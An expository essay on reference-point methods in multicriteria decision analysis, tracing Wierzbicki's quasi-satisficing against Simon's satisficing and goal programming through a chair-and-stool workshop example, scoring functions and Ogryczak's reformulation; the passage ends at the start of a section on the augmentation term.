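# Reference-point methods and satisficing: why they keep improving past an attainable target

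## Targets, Pareto efficiency and three kinds of aspiration

Reference-point methods are mathematical procedures for decisions that people judge by several quantities at once. The decision-maker names a desired level for each quantity, and a computer uses those levels to search a model of the possible plans for a suitable one. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, traces the approach to work that he and his colleagues began around 1980 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. They wanted a tool for analysing environmental models, and engineering designers later used it too.

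Reference-point methods take the idea of a desired level from satisficing, Herbert Simon's account of how people settle for what is good enough. But when the desired levels turn out to be easy to reach, the methods keep improving past them.

### Why several criteria seldom give one best plan

Emmerich and Deutz (2025) open their lecture notes, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, with a traveller who wants a journey from one country to another to be fast, cheap and convenient. They remark that the traveller probably cannot have all three. Each quantity that matters to the traveller is a criterion, and a plan's outcome vector, written q, lists the value the plan achieves on each criterion. By convention, more of each criterion is better, so a criterion such as price, where less is better, has its sign changed.

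For example, a small workshop has ten hours of labour, and one hour makes either one chair or one stool. A plan to make q1 chairs and q2 stools is feasible if neither number is negative and q1 + q2 is at most 10. Fractions are allowed, so half an hour can make half a chair. On a graph with chairs on the horizontal axis and stools on the vertical axis, the feasible plans form a triangle with corners at (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10).

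A plan is Pareto-efficient if no feasible plan does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. The plan (5,4) is not efficient, because it leaves an hour unused and the workshop could make (5,5) or (6,4) instead. Every plan on the sloping edge of the triangle, where q1 + q2 equals 10, is efficient, including (9,1) and (2,8), and the definition doesn't help anyone choose among these plans. *Reference Point Method with Lex Min-Ordering*, a paper on one version of the method, notes more generally that the instruction to maximize every criterion rules out only the obviously inferior plans and leaves the entire efficient set to choose from. To get down to one plan, somebody has to add information about what the person wants. This can be weights on the criteria, a full utility function, or a list of desired levels, which many people find easier to supply than the other two.

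A plan meets the looser condition of weak efficiency if no feasible plan improves all criteria together. Suppose the workshop has wood for only six chairs. Then (6,1) is weakly efficient, because no feasible plan has more chairs. It is still a poor plan, because (6,4) has as many chairs and three more stools. Wierzbicki considers weak efficiency too weak for practical use, and some technical parts of reference-point methods exist only to exclude plans like (6,1).

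Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support*, state an "axiom of efficiency": a person who is certain of having listed every relevant outcome has no rational reason to be satisfied with an inefficient one. They stress this condition. Whether a plan is efficient depends on which outcomes are listed. The plan with four chairs, two stools and four free hours is wasteful if only chairs and stools are listed, but if the workers value their free time, then unworked hours are a third criterion and the plan is efficient. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki add that a list may also be incomplete because a person does not know, or does not want to consider, what matters to other people affected by the decision, or is still finding out what he himself wants.

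### Simon's satisficing

Simon's doubts about maximizing go back to a field study of public playground management in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, which he recalls in his 1978 Nobel lecture. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and appeared to agree on the objectives, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between physical upkeep and the supervision of play. According to his economics books, the managers should have compared what another dollar would bring in each use and moved money until the returns balanced. Simon concluded that they could not do this, because nobody had a measurable relation between spending and results and the two sides had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw a place where children play with adult guidance.

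In the classical model of rational choice, as Simon describes it, a person must know all the alternatives, know or be able to compute their consequences, and compare those consequences on one consistent scale. Satisficing requires far less. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative they should find, examines alternatives as they appear, and chooses the first that meets the aspiration, ending the search. Simon adds that the aspiration level changes with experience, rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling in harsher surroundings.

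Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, had put this into mathematical form with the example of a man selling his house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. His pay-off function is 1 for a satisfactory price and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. Simon called such functions "flat" in a 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation.

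Simon himself raises the obvious objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000. He gives more than one answer, and the answers lead to two different ideas of satisficing.

One answer is that the offers may not arrive together. The seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. He uses the threshold to decide when to stop waiting, and he still prefers more money to less. In the appendix to the 1955 paper, if several offers above the day's acceptance price come in on the same day, the seller takes the highest. Simon derives the best acceptance price by maximizing. For each day, it equals the price the seller can expect on average if the house stays unsold that day and he sets his later acceptance prices optimally. If he can expect $15,000 on average by waiting, he should refuse $14,000 and take $16,000. A seller who lacks the probabilities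 needed for this calculation will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust until he gets one he accepts.

Another answer is that the two-valued function may be a fair approximation to what the seller cares about. If additional dollars quickly lose their value to him, the difference between $16,000 and $25,000 may hardly matter. In the limit, he is indifferent among all outcomes above the threshold. Simon's chess player is a clear example. When he finds a forced mate, he generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate, and he loses nothing because all wins are worth the same to him.

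Satisficing can thus mean stopping early or being indifferent among acceptable outcomes. If both offers are available at once, the seller who stops early takes the $25,000, while the indifferent seller could choose by tossing a coin. When offers come one at a time, the two sellers may behave identically, which is perhaps why people easily confuse the two ideas.

Simon extends the flat pay-off to several criteria, which is the form relevant to reference-point methods. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige has no common unit for them. Simon gives each criterion i its own aspiration level k_i and calls an outcome satisfactory if V_i ≥ k_i for every i. The person then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which requires no weights. On a graph with two criteria, the satisfactory outcomes fill the region above and to the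 right of the point (k_1, k_2), and the rule does not rank them. In the decision-analysis literature, a strict satisficer treats all outcomes in that region as equally good.

The distinction between stopping and indifference begins to matter when a computer does the searching. A program with a model of the workshop can find a better plan with very little computation, so the case for stopping early mostly disappears. A person who really is indifferent above the threshold still has no reason to go on. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki make a related argument. Simon's school held that people could not maximize because the problems were too hard. By 1988 Lewandowski and Wierzbicki no longer found this entirely convincing, given what computers could solve, and thought the relevant question was whether people should maximize. They saw at least two reasons for holding back. In situations like the tragedy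 of the commons, where each party's best move ruins a shared resource, individual maximizing leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. And a person who always applies the decision that currently looks best never probes the situation, so he may end up with decisions that are optimal for a different problem from the one he has.

### The claim about reference-point methods

Wierzbicki defines satisficing more strictly than Simon does. In the 1998 report, he describes Simon's decision maker as seeking outcomes as close as possible to the aspiration levels when these are out of reach, and outcomes equal to them when they are attainable, at which point improvement stops. But Simon's seller would accept $16,000 even though it is $1,000 above his aspiration. When Simon's decision maker finds nothing satisfactory, he may lower his aspiration or widen the search instead of settling for the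 closest outcome. Wierzbicki's description is closer to goal programming, which minimizes deviations from stated targets and so stops improving once it reaches them. When he contrasts his own methods with "satisficing", he is therefore partly contrasting them with a simplified version of Simon's idea.

Wierzbicki distinguishes three cases according to where the aspiration point a, the list of desired levels, lies. If a is not attainable, the method returns an efficient outcome that is in some sense uniformly close to it. If a is itself efficient, which he describes as attainable without any surplus, the method returns exactly a. If a is attainable with some surplus, the method returns an outcome uniformly better than a. He calls this "coming close or better", and the behaviour as a whole quasi-satisficing.

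The last of these cases explains why reference-point methods keep improving past an attainable target. Whatever aspiration point the user names, the method returns a Pareto-efficient plan. If the target is attainable with room above it, the method therefore keeps improving until it can raise one criterion only by lowering another. *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) already contains the three cases, though its title still uses "satisficing" rather than "quasi-satisficing".

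Wierzbicki leaves open whether people would or should optimize, but he argues that a good computer program should take its user's aspiration levels as simple instructions, without trying to guess his utility function, and otherwise behave like a perfectly rational decision maker. In practice, the program maximizes an achievement function, a single score that depends on the aspiration point. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki add that a program misinforms the user if it proposes an inefficient plan, and that if he wants to settle for one, he should do so knowingly.

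Under their definition of quasi-satisficing, a decision maker whose levels are attainable "can choose either to further maximize" or to forgo maximization for some additional good reason, such as reaching a cooperative solution with others. So in 1988 the word describes a person who may stop, whereas in 1998 it describes a program that improves on any attainable point unless someone intervenes.

### Three aspiration points for the workshop

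Suppose the workshop's planner states desired numbers of chairs and stools. In the diagram, the aspiration points A, B and C cover Wierzbicki's three cases. The dots are feasible plans in whole numbers, and the stars mark the efficient edge.

```
stools
 10 |  *
  9 |  .  *
  8 |  .  .  *
  7 |  .  .  .  *
  6 |  .  .  .  .  *           A
  5 |  .  .  .  .  .  *
  4 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  *
  3 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  B
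  2 |  .  .  .  .  C  .  .  .  *
  1 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  *
  0 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  *
    +---------------------------------
       0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10  chairs
```

Point A, (8,6), would take fourteen hours, four more than the workshop has. It therefore lies outside the triangle, and the planner must accept fewer chairs, fewer stools or fewer of both. Point B, (7,3), takes exactly ten hours, so it lies on the efficient edge and the workshop can deliver it.

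Point C, the planner's target of four chairs and two stools, takes six of the ten hours. The feasible plans that match or exceed it form a triangle with corners at (4,2), (8,2) and (4,6). A planner who is indifferent above the aspiration levels regards every plan in that triangle as equally good, including C itself, which leaves four hours unused. A planner who looks at plans one at a time and stops at the first good one could also end up anywhere in the triangle, depending on which plan comes up first. If only chairs and stools matter, the axiom of efficiency narrows the choice to the side from (8,2) to (4,6), where all ten hours go into furniture, but it doesn't determine which plan on that side to choose.

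## Wierzbicki's 1980 model of a boss and a staff

When the workshop's planner names point C, he asks for four chairs and two stools but doesn't say which of the many better plans he would prefer. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki imagines a small organization in which a boss states desired levels and a technical staff makes that choice as it works out a plan. He asks how a good staff would respond to levels that are too high, exactly right or too low, and then looks for a mathematical function that produces the same responses.

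Wierzbicki started from an organization partly because he doubted that utility functions describe single decisions well. He argues that the consumer of economic theory is an average over thousands of decisions, which leaves out the circumstances that shape each one. A real shopper often carries a list that the family helped to write, and a manufacturer buying equipment has to meet safety standards. Economists can add such things to a utility model as fixed constraints, but people can get around some of them with ingenuity or by giving up something else, so Wierzbicki wanted a softer tool. He also had planning models in mind. A model of an economy describes infinitely many options implicitly, so somebody has to generate a few that lie near what the decision-maker wants.

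### Four assumptions about the organization

The boss gives the staff an aspiration level for each criterion. The staff studies the possible actions, checks whether the levels are attainable and proposes one or several detailed plans. The boss then accepts a plan, or changes his levels and sends the staff back to work. Wierzbicki makes four idealizing assumptions about the two parties:

1. Both sides see the goals clearly and completely. They work from the same list of criteria, including any that matter to only one side, and they agree on what counts as an improvement in each. They need not agree on how much one criterion is worth in terms of another.
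2. The boss is consistent. He never prefers a plan that is worse on one criterion and equal on the rest. Otherwise his preferences can take any form.
3. The staff is dedicated and efficient. Dedication is the same consistency that the boss has. Efficiency means that the staff actually maximizes its own preferences and proposes only nondominated plans, which is Wierzbicki's preferred term for Pareto-efficient ones.
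4. The staff takes the aspiration levels seriously and strives to attain them.

Wierzbicki calls the last assumption crucial, and the workshop shows why. Suppose the staff thinks a chair is worth two stools. It is dedicated, since it always prefers more furniture to less, and efficient if it uses all ten hours. But left to its own preferences, it will propose ten chairs and no stools, whatever numbers the planner writes down.

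### The staff's answer in each case

If the aspiration point is out of reach, like A at (8,6), the staff must propose efficient plans that match it as closely as possible. The staff decides what "closely" means, because it should not bother the boss too much.

If the levels are just attainable, like B at (7,3), the staff has the least freedom. It must propose at least one plan that matches them exactly, though it can add alternatives. Wierzbicki considers this case the simplest and the most important, because a boss who names an efficient outcome always gets it.

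If the levels are attainable with surplus, like C at (4,2), the staff can follow its own preferences, but only in dividing the surplus. It could propose (8,2), (4,6) or anything between them on the efficient edge. It could not propose (9,1), which is efficient but one stool short, or (4,2), which is not efficient. Here too the staff should present one or more finished plans for the boss's approval rather than keep asking him how to divide the surplus.

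Wierzbicki formalizes this by comparing the set of outcomes that the staff prefers to the boss's levels with the set of outcomes that are better than those levels on the criteria both sides have agreed on. He requires the first set to approximate the second closely, and he calls this the axiom of order approximation. If the boss asks for (7,3), the staff may privately like (8,2) a little more, but must not choose it because it is not an improvement by the agreed standard. He writes that a perfect staff is "not to guess or bargain about what might be marginally better."

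### From the staff to a scoring function

Wierzbicki represents the staff's preferences with a score s(q − a), which depends on the differences between what a plan achieves, q, and what the boss asked for, a. An ordinary value function does not depend on the aspiration point a. Wierzbicki requires the score to have three properties.

The score must preserve order. It is strictly order-preserving if it goes up whenever every criterion goes up, and strongly order-preserving, which is a stronger condition, if it goes up whenever at least one criterion goes up and none goes down. Ordinary value functions normally preserve order too.

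The score must also represent or approximate the order. It is order-representing if s(q − a) ≥ 0 exactly when q_i ≥ a_i for every criterion i. With an order-representing score, the outcomes that score zero or more for point C fill the region above and to the right of (4,2), including its edges. An order-approximating score is zero or more in that region and possibly in a thin strip outside it, where a plan misses one level by very little and exceeds another by a lot.

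No score can be both strongly order-preserving and order-representing, so a function has to combine strict order preservation with order representation, or strong order preservation with order approximation. For example, suppose the score changes without jumps and the aspiration point is (4,2), meaning four chairs and two stools. Strong order preservation requires the plan (8,2) to score more than (4,2), which scores at least zero. But a plan with eight chairs and slightly fewer than two stools has to score below zero, and such plans can be arbitrarily close to (8,2), so (8,2) can't score more than zero.

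The remaining requirement is that, when the aspiration point is out of reach, maximizing the score should mean minimizing some distance between that point and the efficient outcomes. When the point is attainable, it should mean maximizing the surplus or allocating it among the criteria. This requirement is looser than the other two. *A Methodological Guide to Multiobjective Optimization* (Wierzbicki, 1979) presents the conditions on distance and surplus only as guidelines for constructing functions.

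### Two lemmas and the boss's control

The first lemma in the 1980 paper, which was already well known, is that any outcome that maximizes a strongly order-preserving score over the feasible plans is efficient. If another feasible plan did better on one criterion and no worse on the others, it would have a higher score. With a strictly order-preserving score, the same argument excludes only plans that another feasible plan beats on every criterion, so the maximum is guaranteed to be weakly efficient.

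The second lemma concerns a boss who names an efficient outcome as his aspiration point. If the score is order-preserving and order-representing, its maximum over the feasible plans is zero, and the named outcome attains it. Suppose the planner names (7,3), meaning seven chairs and three stools. The plan (7,3) matches this aspiration exactly, so its score is zero. Any other plan with a positive score would need at least seven chairs and three stools, because only such plans score zero or more. No other feasible plan has that many of both, since (7,3) is efficient.

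Wierzbicki concludes from this that the boss can obtain any efficient outcome, whatever the staff's other preferences are, just by setting the aspiration point at that outcome. If several plans tie for the maximum, Wierzbicki takes the one nearest to the aspiration point. If the score only approximates the order, the boss can reach slightly fewer outcomes, because he cannot count on those from which a tiny sacrifice on one criterion would bring a large gain on another.

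The proof of the second lemma does not depend on the shape of the set of feasible outcomes, which is an advantage over weights. Büsing, Goetzmann and colleagues (2012), in *Reference Point Methods and Approximation in Multicriteria Optimization*, give an example with three routes whose travel time and fuel use are (10,1), (6,6) and (1,10). Many drivers would find the balanced route attractive, but no choice of weights selects it. With equal weights its total is 12, against 11 for each of the others, and any other weights favor one of the extreme routes even more. A driver who names (6,6) as the aspiration point gets the balanced route, because each of the others is worse than (6,6) on one criterion. Büsing and colleagues use only reference points at least as good as the best value of each criterion taken separately, so no target can be attained with surplus and they only need to minimize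 a distance.

The corollary covers only efficient outcomes. While chairs and stools are the only criteria, the boss cannot obtain (4,2) from this staff by naming it or any other target, because the staff never proposes a plan that wastes four hours.

### The 1980 function in the workshop

Among several examples of suitable scores, Wierzbicki singles out a piecewise-linear function as one of the most useful:

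s(q − a) = min( ρ · min_i (q_i − a_i), Σ_i (q_i − a_i) )

The score is either a constant ρ times the smallest difference between outcome and aspiration or the sum of all the differences, whichever is smaller. In *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980) minimize the same function with its sign reversed and state that ρ must be at least the number of criteria.

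This condition on ρ determines what happens below the target. Suppose there are n criteria and the worst one falls short by d. No criterion falls short by more than d, so the sum of the differences is at least −n·d. The other number is −ρ·d, which is no greater than −n·d if ρ is at least n. The score is therefore −ρ·d whenever any criterion falls short. The staff minimizes the largest shortfall, and a surplus elsewhere cannot make up for it.

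Above the target, the score equals the sum of the surpluses as long as the smallest surplus is at least 1/ρ of that sum. If the smallest surplus is less than that, the score is ρ times the smallest surplus. Wierzbicki describes the smallest surplus in functions of this type as having a "guaranteed" share.

With two criteria and ρ = 4, the workshop's plans have these scores:

| Aspiration point | Plan | Differences | 4 × smallest | Sum | Score |
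|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8,6) | (6,4) | −2, −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| A (8,6) | (7,3) | −1, −3 | −12 | −4 | −12 |
| B (7,3) | (7,3) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (7,3) | (6,4) | −1, 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| C (4,2) | (4,2) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (4,2) | (8,2) | 4, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C (4,2) | (7,3) | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (4,2) | (6,4) | 2, 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C (4,2) | (5,5) | 1, 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For point A, the best plan is (6,4), which falls two short on each criterion. For point B, the best plan is B itself. For point C, every plan on the efficient edge from (5,5) to (7,3) scores 4, including fractional ones such as (5.5,4.5), and no feasible plan scores more. The planner's own target scores zero, as does (8,2), because all of its surplus is in chairs.

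The staff regards the plans from (5,5) to (7,3) as equally good, and the constant ρ determines the width of this range. If ρ is 2, the sum has no effect and (6,4) is the only best plan. If ρ is 100, the range covers almost the whole side from (8,2) to (4,6).

Other scores can divide the surplus differently. Wierzbicki also considers the product of the surpluses, which again gives (6,4) for point C. Another of the 1980 functions maximizes one criterion and treats the levels of the others as soft constraints, with a penalty for missing them. If it maximizes chairs and the penalty is 4 for each missing stool, point C leads to (8,2). All of these scores give (7,3) when the planner asks for (7,3).

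Wierzbicki concludes that the form of the score is secondary and can be left to an optimization specialist, since the decision-maker can get whatever he wants by changing the aspiration point. That holds for a boss who keeps adjusting his levels until he is satisfied. But a boss who asks for (4,2) once and takes the first answer gets six chairs and four stools from one specialist and eight chairs and two stools from another. The easier his target, the more the result depends on the specialist's choice of score.

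The function also has a technical weakness, because it is strictly but not strongly order-preserving. Suppose again that the workshop has wood for only six chairs, and that the planner asks for eight chairs and one stool. Every plan with six chairs falls two chairs short and scores −8, however many stools it includes. So the program could return (6,0), although (6,4) uses the same amount of wood and gives four more stools.

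Kallio and colleagues describe how to fix this by adding a very small positive multiple of each difference to the score. This augmentation term breaks the tie in favour of (6,4), and they prove that the result is then always Pareto-efficient. However, the score then only approximates the order, since a large enough surplus on one criterion can offset a tiny shortfall on another. They set the multiple to zero in their own program, so it could in principle return plans like (6,0).

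The function is easy to compute when the model is linear, because the task becomes an ordinary linear programming problem that software of the time could solve. The program adds a variable y and maximizes it, subject to y being no greater than the sum of the differences and no greater than ρ times each difference. Kallio and colleagues report that their system could handle up to 99 criteria and between 1,000 and 2,000 constraints, and they tested it on a forest-sector model with 20 criteria.

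### How the sign of the maximum tests a target

The staff also has to tell the boss whether his levels were attainable. With an order-preserving and order-representing score, the maximum itself gives the answer:

- If the maximum is negative, the aspiration point is unattainable.
- If it is zero, the point is attainable and at least weakly efficient.
- If it is positive, the point is attainable and some feasible plan beats it on every criterion.

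Because of the requirements on the score, the planner can judge a target by the sign of the maximum score. If no feasible plan reaches all the levels, every feasible plan scores below zero. If a feasible plan exceeds all the levels, it scores above zero, which is the aspiration point's own score. The workshop's three targets give maxima of −8, 0 and 4, so the planner learns that A is out of reach, B is exactly attainable and C is too modest. He doesn't need a diagram of the feasible plans, which would be impossible to draw with 20 criteria.

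A target can have a maximum of zero without being efficient. In the workshop with wood for six chairs, the target (6,1) has a maximum of zero because it is weakly efficient, even though (6,4) is also feasible.

Wierzbicki points out that weights and ordinary value functions cannot provide this test. In the three-route example, a driver asks for a travel time of 6 and a fuel cost of 5. With equal weights, the target and the route (10,1) both total 11, so comparing totals suggests that the target is within reach, although no route achieves both levels. The 1980 function with ρ = 4 gives the balanced route a score of −4, because it uses one unit too much fuel. The other two routes score lower, so the maximum is negative, which shows that the target is out of reach.

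### Does the staff satisfice?

Wierzbicki anticipates the objection that his staff is too perfect for a model of satisficing. People settle for satisfactory decisions mainly because they have no time to optimize, yet his staff always finds an efficient plan. He gives two answers. First, a definition of "conditional efficiency" could include the time available to the staff, though he only suggests this idea. Second, the staff does not have to optimize a value function for the whole organization. It only has to avoid proposing plans that can clearly be improved. The boss can optimize the value function, if he wishes, by changing his aspiration levels.

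The suggestion about time would bring the model closer to Simon. A natural reading is that the staff should never propose a plan when it has already found a better one, so it could stop searching whenever its time ran out. The other answer helps the boss more than the staff. He doesn't have to state a complete utility function, but the staff still has to search all the feasible plans to be sure that none beats its proposal. This is trivial in the workshop, and a computer can do it for a linear model, but for a human staff with a real project it is about as hard as optimizing. Wierzbicki accepts that no real organization matches his ideal, since staff members bargain and bosses are inconsistent. When he published the model again in a 1981 book, the abstract described it as an "idealized version" of satisficing.

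"Satisficing" fits the boss better than the staff. The boss works with levels, needs no weights and can accept a plan as soon as he likes it, while the staff maximizes a score in all three cases. Wierzbicki speaks of the staff's "limited rationality", but in a different sense from Simon's. Simon's decision-makers lack knowledge and computing power, whereas the staff in the model is limited only by having to put the boss's levels ahead of its own preferences.

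Even the boss is not a satisficer in every sense. Stated in words, the consistency assumption is only that he never prefers the worse of two plans. A person who is indifferent above his levels could satisfy that. But the mathematical version requires strictly monotonic preferences, so the boss must prefer (6,4) to (4,2). This excludes Simon's house seller with the flat pay-off function.

The staff's improvement on an easy target therefore comes from the assumption that it is dedicated and efficient. Taking the boss's levels seriously would not be enough. The second lemma and the corollary don't need this assumption, because they hold for a score that never falls when a criterion rises, even if it stays flat above the target. A staff that stopped improving once it reached the levels would still deliver any efficient outcome the boss named. But its best score would be zero for both B and C,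 so the boss would not learn that C was too modest.

In another 1979 paper, *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki illustrates why he wanted improvement with an example from his own shopping. He sets out to buy milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and if he has enough money he might also buy the boy a toy and himself a gardening tool. He says he is thinking in terms of goals, and if they are attainable he might want to improve them. This is a plausible account of how people treat targets, but the shopper only *might* buy more, and he can instead go home with the change. The staff has no such option, because unspent hours or money have no value in the model unless they are on the list of criteria.

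Wierzbicki uses the staff again in the 1998 report to illustrate quasi-satisficing. He writes that if the boss's levels are easy to reach, the perfect staff "does not stop working and start gossiping over drinks", and adds that only a computer program could be so perfect all the time.

The boss does have one way to make the staff leave hours unused. He can list free hours as a third criterion, following Wierzbicki's recommendation to treat resources such as time and budget as criteria, with the boss's allocation as the aspiration level. The staff must return a target of (4,2,4) exactly, because it is efficient. But if the boss asks for only three free hours, one hour is left over, and the staff will divide it among chairs, stools and rest as it sees fit.

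## Ogryczak and Lahoda's rewriting of goal programming

Wierzbicki assumed that the staff in his account would improve on an easy target. Goal programming, which the operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed in 1961, also starts from desired levels, but it stops when it reaches them. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, rewrote the reference-point method as a goal program and traced the difference to the sign of one group of weights.

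### Why goal programming stops

For each criterion i, goal programming expresses the gap between the outcome and the aspiration level as a shortfall n_i and a surplus p_i:

q_i + n_i − p_i = a_i

Neither number can be negative, and at least one of them is zero. If the workshop's planner asks for (4,2), the plan (7,1) has a surplus of three chairs and a shortfall of one stool.

The program selects the plan with the smallest deviations. Charnes and Cooper minimized a weighted sum, Σ (v_i n_i + w_i p_i), where v_i and w_i are the penalties per unit of shortfall and surplus. Minmax goal programming minimizes the largest weighted deviation, and lexicographic goal programming handles the goals in order of priority. Ogryczak and Lahoda point out that all these versions require nonnegative weights, a condition that is seldom stated.

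Under this condition, no plan can have a total weighted deviation below zero. A plan that matches the target exactly has a deviation of zero, so it is optimal whenever it is feasible. As Ogryczak and Lahoda put it, "we receive exactly what we ask for even if we could get something better." For the target (4,2), goal programming returns (4,2) and leaves four hours unused. With all weights equal to 1, the plan (6,4) has a total deviation of 4, because the program counts two extra chairs and two extra stools as errors.

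If the planner sets the surplus weights to zero, every plan with at least four chairs and two stools has zero penalty, and the software can return any of them. Like Simon's house seller, this planner is indifferent between outcomes above his aspiration levels.

Goal programming can also return a wasteful plan when the target is out of reach. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two criteria to minimize, where the efficient outcomes lie on the line from (1,2) to (2,1) and the target is (0,3). The target is unattainable because the first criterion cannot go below 1. Goal programming gives (1,3), although (1,2) is feasible and better on the second criterion. Because (1,3) meets the second target exactly, moving to (1,2) would add a deviation on the second criterion without reducing the deviation of 1 on the first. Ogryczak and Lahoda state that (1,3) is optimal in every standard version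 of goal programming, whatever the non-negative weights.

### A negative weight on the good side

In Ogryczak and Lahoda's model, a deviation on the good side of the target lowers the cost. For the workshop, where more is better, this means that the program minimizes the largest value of

v_i n_i − w_i p_i

over the criteria. The weights v_i and w_i are still positive numbers, but a minus sign now stands in front of the surplus. Their own formulas put it in front of the deviation below the target, because they minimize their criteria. They call this small alteration "a crucial change in the GP philosophy", GP being goal programming.

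With all weights equal to 1, the plan (4,2) still has an objective value of zero for the target (4,2), but zero is no longer the minimum. The plan (7,3) has a value of −1, because its smaller surplus is one stool, and (6,4) has the minimum value, −2. The program therefore goes past this target, just as it approaches a target out of reach, because each step lowers the objective value.

Several plans may tie for the minimum in the first step, so the model then picks the tied plan with the smallest sum of the same terms, v_i n_i − w_i p_i. Ogryczak and Lahoda prove two propositions about the result.

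By Proposition 1, the chosen plan is always efficient, for any aspiration levels and any positive weights. The argument is much the same as for Wierzbicki's first lemma. A plan that was better on one criterion and no worse on the rest would have no larger maximum and a smaller sum, so it would have been the solution instead. Each w_i must be greater than zero, because otherwise an improvement above the target would leave the sum unchanged.

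Proposition 2 states that the model satisfies what Ogryczak and Lahoda call Assumption 1, that the decision-maker prefers any outcome that meets all the aspiration levels to any outcome that misses at least one. A plan has a positive term exactly when it misses a level, so if some feasible plan meets all the levels, the model will choose one that does.

Assumption 1 does not require any improvement above the target, and even Simon's seller with the flat pay-off would accept it. The improvement comes from the requirement of efficiency, as it does with Wierzbicki's staff, and the negative weight builds that requirement into the formula.

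In the two-cost example, the negative weight changes the result from (1,3) to (1,2). Every feasible plan costs at least 1 on the first criterion, so with equal weights all plans from (1,2) to (1,4) tie in the first step. The second step selects (1,2) because, with the negative weight, a lower second cost reduces the sum. If the weight on the good side were positive, the same two steps would select (1,3).

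Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, shows that the program can leave out the rule that one of the two deviations must be zero, as long as the reward per unit on the good side is smaller than the penalty per unit on the bad side. Without that rule, a reward larger than the penalty would let the program add 100 imaginary chairs to both the surplus and the shortfall. The equation would still balance, and the objective value would fall although the plan had not changed.

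Ogryczak also compares the methods on a small problem. The decision-maker wants to minimize x1 and x2, subject to 3·x1 + 4·x2 ≥ 30, x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≥ 3, so the efficient outcomes run from (2,6) to (6,3). He gives weight 1 to deviations on the bad side and 0.9 to deviations on the good side, with a minus sign in the rewritten model. Four of his eight targets give these results, with an asterisk for each inefficient plan:

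| Target | Smallest weighted sum | Smallest largest deviation | Rewritten model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (2,6) | (4.29,4.29) | (4.29,4.29) |
| (1,8) | (2,8)* | (2,6.89)* | (2,6) |
| (5,5) | (5,5)* | (5,5)* | (4.29,4.29) |
| (8,2) | (8,3)* | (6.89,3)* | (6,3) |

The target (5,5) is attainable, and both standard versions of goal programming return it unchanged. The rewritten model improves it to (4.29,4.29), the same point it returns for the unattainable target (0,0).

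Even a careful planner might name a target like (5,5) because, as Ogryczak argues, nobody can say beforehand which targets are good in a complex real decision. Goal programming is the right tool when a person wants to hit a level exactly. Luque, Ruiz and colleagues make this exception in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*, where they say that penalizing deviations on both sides is otherwise meaningless. They describe the same change in terms of distance. The distance from the target is the largest weighted absolute gap, and removing the absolute-value sign gives the usual achievement function. With the sign in place, an attainable target is its own closest point, so minimizing the distance returns it.

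The same problem still affects how researchers evaluate search algorithms. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, examined a measure that averages the distance from each plan an algorithm finds to the user's target. When the target is attainable, this measure can rank a set of plans above another set that is better on every criterion, because the worse plans are closer to the target.

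### Ogryczak's comparison of the two preferences

Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, distinguishes the two methods by the preferences they assume. Classical goal programming assumes that no outcome is better than the aspiration point. The reference-point method assumes that the aspiration point is better than any outcome that misses at least one level. It also assumes strict monotonicity, meaning that improving one criterion without worsening another always gives a better outcome. Wierzbicki assumed the same of the boss in his example.

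The first two assumptions are compatible, since goal programming with positive weights satisfies both, as does a person with Simon's flat pay-off. Strict monotonicity conflicts with the claim that nothing is better than the aspiration point (4,2), because (6,4) has more of everything.

Ogryczak justifies the continued improvement as a form of learning, in which people try to raise their aspirations once they have reached all of them. In Simon's account people also raise their aspirations, but only after some experience, and they may then search again. The program instead goes from (4,2) to (6,4) in one calculation, while the planner's stated target remains (4,2).

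Ogryczak does find that the standard method treats aspiration levels too lightly in one respect. Suppose the workshop also makes benches, and the planner asks for four chairs, four stools and two benches. The plan (3,4,2) misses one level by one unit. The plan (3,3,12) misses two levels by one unit each but has ten extra benches. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is one in both plans, so the sum breaks the tie in favour of (3,3,12) because of its extra benches. Someone who takes the levels seriously would probably choose (3,4,2).

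His remedy is a model that minimizes the largest shortfall, then the sum of shortfalls, and uses surpluses only to break ties. Any improvement on a criterion below its level then counts for more than any improvement on a criterion above it. He considers this a better model of quasi-satisficing. Yet even with this absolute priority for the targets, the method does not stop at them. For the target (4,2), every plan that meets both levels has no shortfall, so the program proceeds to the surpluses and again returns (6,4).

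### The augmentation term

Many reference-point programs combine the two steps into one score, which they maximize:

s(q, a) = min_i (q_i − a_i) + ε · Σ_i (q_i − a_i)

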